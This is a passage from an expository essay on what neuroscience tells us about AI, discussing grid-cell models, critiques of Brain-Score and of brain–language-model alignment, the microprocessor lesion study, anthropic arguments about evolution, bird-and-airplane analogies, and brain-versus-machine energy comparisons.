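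The output units stood in for place cells, which fire when an animal is at particular locations. Real place cells don't have the suppressed ring. Their firing areas also vary in size, and many fire at several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units this variety, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grid cells disappeared. The width the researchers chose for the output units' firing areas also determined the spacing of the grids.

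One search covered the range where theory allowed grids, and only one run in 1,086 did better than the ring-shaped output that usually worked. Two runs with the same settings but different random starting points did poorly. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if biologists hadn't already found them.

An earlier study had reported that networks of this kind predicted the activity of mouse neurons nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the networks nonetheless had few grid cells, and that their grids all had the same spacing, whereas a real animal's grids have several. They suspect that networks with more varied activity score higher simply because the weighted sum used to predict the neurons has more varied signals to combine. Scores did rise with variety across the networks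 they examined, but they caution that this correlation is not strong evidence.

#### The defenders' reply

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) answered the charge that the result is fragile by arguing that their theory correctly predicts when grid cells appear and when they don't. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't explain why the brain would use a ring that real place cells lack.

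In a later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) are less critical of the general approach. They point out that needing a narrow range of settings doesn't rule a model out, because the brain could use those settings. They consider the unrealistic ring more serious. But they also find that several kinds of network learn grid cells when they have to track position, represent it accurately and keep their activity low and nonnegative. Models that only represent position can also produce hexagonal patterns, but the patterns of different units point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in animals, so the task explains part of the resemblance.

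Even when a trained network has grid cells, as the brain does, the mechanisms seem to differ. In the best-supported account of the brain, some grid cells also respond to the direction of movement, and these cells push activity from one grid cell to the next. Measured connections between neurons fit this account. In standard trained networks, units with striped firing patterns track movement along separate directions. The grid cells are a by-product, and the networks can track position without them. An engineer who assumed that damaging grid cells would have the same effect in both systems would be wrong.

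A published review of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* describes a logical problem. A model can help biologists test what a circuit is for if they already know its constraints, or find its constraints if they already know what it is for. Critics say that some grid-cell models tried to establish both at once.

### Do vision and language models work like brains?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object more broadly to scoring networks by how well they predict data. Their main example is Brain-Score, a benchmark that combines brain recordings and behavioral tests to rate how closely a network resembles primate vision. One of the studies it uses compared photographs with line drawings, among other conditions, to test how much people and networks rely on shape. Brain-Score averages over the conditions, which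 removes the contrast the experimenters set up.

A digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly, though one has a circuit and the other has gears. Bowers and colleagues use this example to argue for controlled experiments that change one feature of a picture and check whether people and networks react in the same way. They say that networks tested like this account for almost no findings from psychology. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) adds that networks' strategies were growing less like people's as networks became larger and more accurate.

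Brain-Score's defenders replied in *Let's move forward* (2023) that the critics had produced no alternative model, and that testing one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. They planned to add more comparisons to the benchmark. Bowers et al. answered that they had proposed judging neural networks by what they explain, not abandoning them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a benchmark that reported each experimental condition separately would meet much of the criticism and still let researchers compare models on a common scale.

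A similar problem arises in language research. Suppose people read short passages in a brain scanner, and researchers use a language model's activations for each sentence to predict the scans. The signal drifts slowly, so neighboring sentences produce similar scans whatever they mean. If researchers test on randomly chosen sentences, nearly every test sentence has a neighbor in the data they used for fitting. A predictor that uses only each sentence's position in the passage can then do well.

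In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues found that a predictor of this kind outperformed language models on data from an influential earlier study. The group's 2025 follow-up, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, used stricter tests. Simple features such as a word's position and the rate at which words appeared were competitive with trained language models and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones. Some researchers had taken the untrained models' scores as a sign that the architecture of language models is naturally brain-like, and this result removes most of the support for that idea.

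Language models may have something in common with the brain's language system. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, treat good predictions as evidence that models capture some features relevant to human language, but they say claims about mechanism need further behavioral, temporal, causal and biological evidence.

### Would neuroscience's tools work on a computer chip?

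The microprocessor study mentioned earlier shows how easily the usual tools of neuroscience can lead to a wrong explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had its complete wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors, access that no one has to a mammal's brain.

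Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal loses when the area is damaged. Jonas and Kording tested this method on a simulated microprocessor running three video games, disabling each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games. Transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong belonged to simple circuits, such as adders, that the game happened to need. The usual reasoning would wrongly label them Donkey Kong transistors.

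Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, but those transistors had no special role in handling brightness. None of the analyses recovered the explanation an engineer would give, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and larger units use these to carry out instructions.

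A chip is a harsh test of neuroscience methods, partly because losing one transistor can stop a processor, while a brain tolerates the loss of many neurons. The chip also ran only three video games, which are a poor substitute for an animal's range of behavior. So the study doesn't show that the methods fail equally badly on brains.

Neuroscience's methods have worked better when researchers had a specific mechanism to look for. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that a ring of neurons could track which way an animal is facing, with other neurons moving the activity around the ring as the animal turns. According to Dorrell and Whittington, experimenters have since confirmed such a circuit, most clearly in the fruit fly. An explanation that has passed such a test is a much better basis for predictions about machines than a list of abilities that disappear after brain damage. Someone who sees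 that damage to one brain area impairs planning, and concludes that an AI system needs a planning module, may be making the same mistake as someone who disables a transistor in a chip, sees that only the game Donkey Kong stops working, and concludes that the transistor is specific to that game.

### Was evolution lucky?

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, but that doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. Any beings intelligent enough to consider the question will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the argument from evolution in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

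Suppose intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 suitable planets under one hypothesis and on 1 in a trillion under another, and the universe is large enough to contain intelligent life either way. Under both hypotheses, everyone who looks back at their own history will see that intelligence evolved on their planet.

Whether the success still counts as evidence depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. They all live on planets where intelligence evolved, so finding yourself on such a planet doesn't favor either hypothesis. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who might have existed. The first hypothesis implies 100 billion times as many observers, so your existence favors it by that factor.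 Philosophers have objections to both rules.

The selection effect guarantees success only in our own ancestry, so it does not explain why octopuses and crows also evolved complex behavior. Our last common ancestor with octopuses probably lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. That makes it less likely that evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems required extraordinary luck. But this evidence does not cover the steps that all these animals share, such as the origin of complex cells, or the final step to human intelligence.

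Suppose human evolution depended on several steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. In a model that goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, these steps tend to be roughly evenly spaced on the rare planets where they all happen in time. Five such steps in four billion years would be about 800 million years apart, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, so most of the luck would have come before brains did.

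Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection can be wholly or moderately defused, depending on which rule about observers is right. The difference could be large for anyone who uses evolution to estimate the computation needed for AI. The evolution anchor of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP assumes that one planet's history is enough. If only 1 planet in a trillion succeeds, a blind search would need about

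$$10^{41}\times10^{12}=10^{53}\ \text{FLOP}$$

on average. The selection effect doesn't weaken the brain's value as a proof of possibility, because a system that exists is possible however lucky its origin was. Modern AI also provides evidence that doesn't depend on our ancestry, although language models learned from text that evolved minds wrote.

### Birds, airplanes and unnecessary features

People who doubt that human-level AI is near often point out how complex, mysterious and efficient the brain is. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded by comparing brains to birds. Birds are also complex and efficient, and before 1903 people poorly understood much about how they fly. Airplanes still flew, without feathers or flapping wings, once engines were powerful enough for their weight and pilots could control the aircraft.

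Kokotajlo's argument is about what we should expect to see. Evolution usually produces complicated and efficient designs, even when a simple and wasteful one would serve human purposes. The brain would therefore look much the same whether or not a simple design for AI exists:

$$\frac{P(\text{complex brain}\mid\text{a simple AI design works})}{P(\text{complex brain}\mid\text{no simple AI design works})}\approx 1.$$

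Much of the brain's complexity may exist because brains have to build and feed themselves. Similarly, a bird's wing, unlike an airplane's, has to grow from an egg, repair itself and fold away when the bird lands. If brains would be about equally likely to be this complex whether or not intelligence required it, their complexity should hardly change anyone's mind about how complex an intelligent machine must be.

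This removes a reason to think AI is hard, but it isn't a reason to think AI is easy. Flight is also a convenient example because engineers succeeded at it. They have had much less success building a machine that grows, heals and reproduces as a bird does. A simple design may work if intelligence is more like flight, but the comparison can't establish that it is. The later success of language models, which combine a fairly simple design with a great deal of computation, is better evidence that it is.

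The comparison between brains and machines also depends on the machine's job. Olin-Ammentorp notes that critics compare brain-inspired engineering to gluing feathers to an airplane's wings. He replies that airplanes could carry hundreds of people across the Pacific long before drones could replace carrier pigeons for delivering a single small item. Likewise, a brain feature that a data center doesn't need may still be useful in a small robot.

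### Does efficient thinking depend on living cells?

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the brain's material matters much more than the comparison with flight suggests. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she grants that a computation may be possible in principle on any hardware, but asks which kinds of hardware could run it with resources people could realistically obtain.

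She calls a system practically medium independent if engineers can implement some formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and if that same description can account for everything the system is known to do. A digital computer easily meets both conditions because its designers made software independent of the fine details of the chip. As descriptions of the brain, current artificial networks meet only the first condition, since they leave out nearly all of the brain's chemistry.

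Chirimuuta argues that the brain can't meet both because evolution had to save energy. Her example is a person who signals with one arm. If only two positions count, the arm conveys one bit. If an observer can distinguish 16 angles, the same arm conveys

$$\log_2 16=4\ \text{bits}.$$

The second code conveys more information with the same equipment, but small fluctuations corrupt it more easily, and it wouldn't work with a lamp that can only be on or off. The more a code relies on the particular properties of its material, the harder it is to move to another one. The brain does much of its signaling through local chemical reactions that use little energy, and it uses spikes where signals must travel far or arrive at precise times. Simulating all the relevant chemistry on a digital computer would take an enormous amount of computation. She concludes that human-like AI on digital hardware isn't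 feasible.

This conclusion applies only to human-like AI, by which she means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own methods. She accepts that artificial networks might have an alien kind of intelligence. A machine could therefore do every job in an office without being human-like in her sense, just as an airplane can cross an ocean without being able to do everything a pigeon does.

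The argument for the narrower conclusion also has a gap. The need to save energy makes it likely that the brain uses many properties of its cells, but doesn't show how much each one contributes to thinking. Chirimuuta herself cites a very simple model of the cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She also leaves others to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the chemistry. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether a digital copy would just need a lot of computing power or be physically infeasible.

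Her argument is more persuasive about energy. If the brain runs on 20 watts partly because its chemistry does useful work using almost no energy, an engineer who copies only its wiring and spikes may not match its efficiency.

### How the choice of unit changes the winner

The same brain can look far better or somewhat worse than a machine, depending on what we measure. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison by Jamadar and colleagues in which a brain uses 17 watts and a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts. They describe the gap as up to six orders of magnitude, though those two numbers differ by a factor of about 120,000, which is about five orders of magnitude. The table includes this comparison and others based on figures from earlier sections.

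| What we compare | Brain | Machine | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 17 watts | 2 megawatts for a large cluster | Brain, by 120,000 times |
| Energy per word, many users at once | 6 joules | 0.3 joules for a mid-sized model's GPU | Machine, by 20 times |
| Energy per word, one user | 6 joules | About 20 joules for the same model | Brain, by about 3 times |
| Memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | 288 gigabytes on the largest of 170 chips | Brain, by 200 to 2,000 times |
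| Energy to train one worker | 3.5 megawatt-hours | 50 gigawatt-hours | Brain, by 14,000 times |
| Energy to train a million workers | 3.5 terawatt-hours | 50 gigawatt-hours, then copying | Machine, by 70 times |

Each of these rows can be sound in itself, but it is a mistake to present any one of them as the efficiency of brains or machines in general. Someone planning a robot needs the figure for a single user, while someone planning a chatbot for millions of people needs the figure for many. It is safest to decide what the comparison is for before working out which is more efficient.

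Forecasters who use biological anchors can also choose the anchor that supports the conclusion they want. They can use the lifetime anchor to make AI seem close or the evolution anchor to make it seem distant, and in either case say that they relied on biology.

### Checking a claim about 20 watts

People often claim that because the brain runs on 20 watts, human-level AI will need little power. The claim combines several of these errors. We can check it by going through the four steps from fact to expectation and asking what "little power" means.

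1. **The fact.** The figure of 20 watts is sound, but it covers only a brain in use, not the body that supports it or the years of learning behind it.

2. **The explanation.** Brains use little power because food was scarce for our ancestors. If Chirimuuta is right, they manage this partly through cheap chemistry that chips can't easily imitate.

3. **The check.** The pressure to save energy is much weaker in a data center, where electricity is cheap compared with skilled labor, than in a robot that runs on a battery.

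4. **The expectation.** The fact alone shows that some physical system can think at a human level on 20 watts. The claim is about the systems that engineers will actually build, and the third step gives little reason to expect those to match the brain.

5. **The unit.** "Little power" could describe one system or all of them together. A billion AI systems as efficient as a brain would draw

$$10^9\times 20\ \text{watts}=20\ \text{gigawatts},$$

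which is about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors.

A defensible version of the claim is that human-level intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but the first machines to achieve it may use much more. To estimate how much more, it would be better to measure the energy current AI systems use on whole tasks, and how quickly that is falling, than to measure the brain again.
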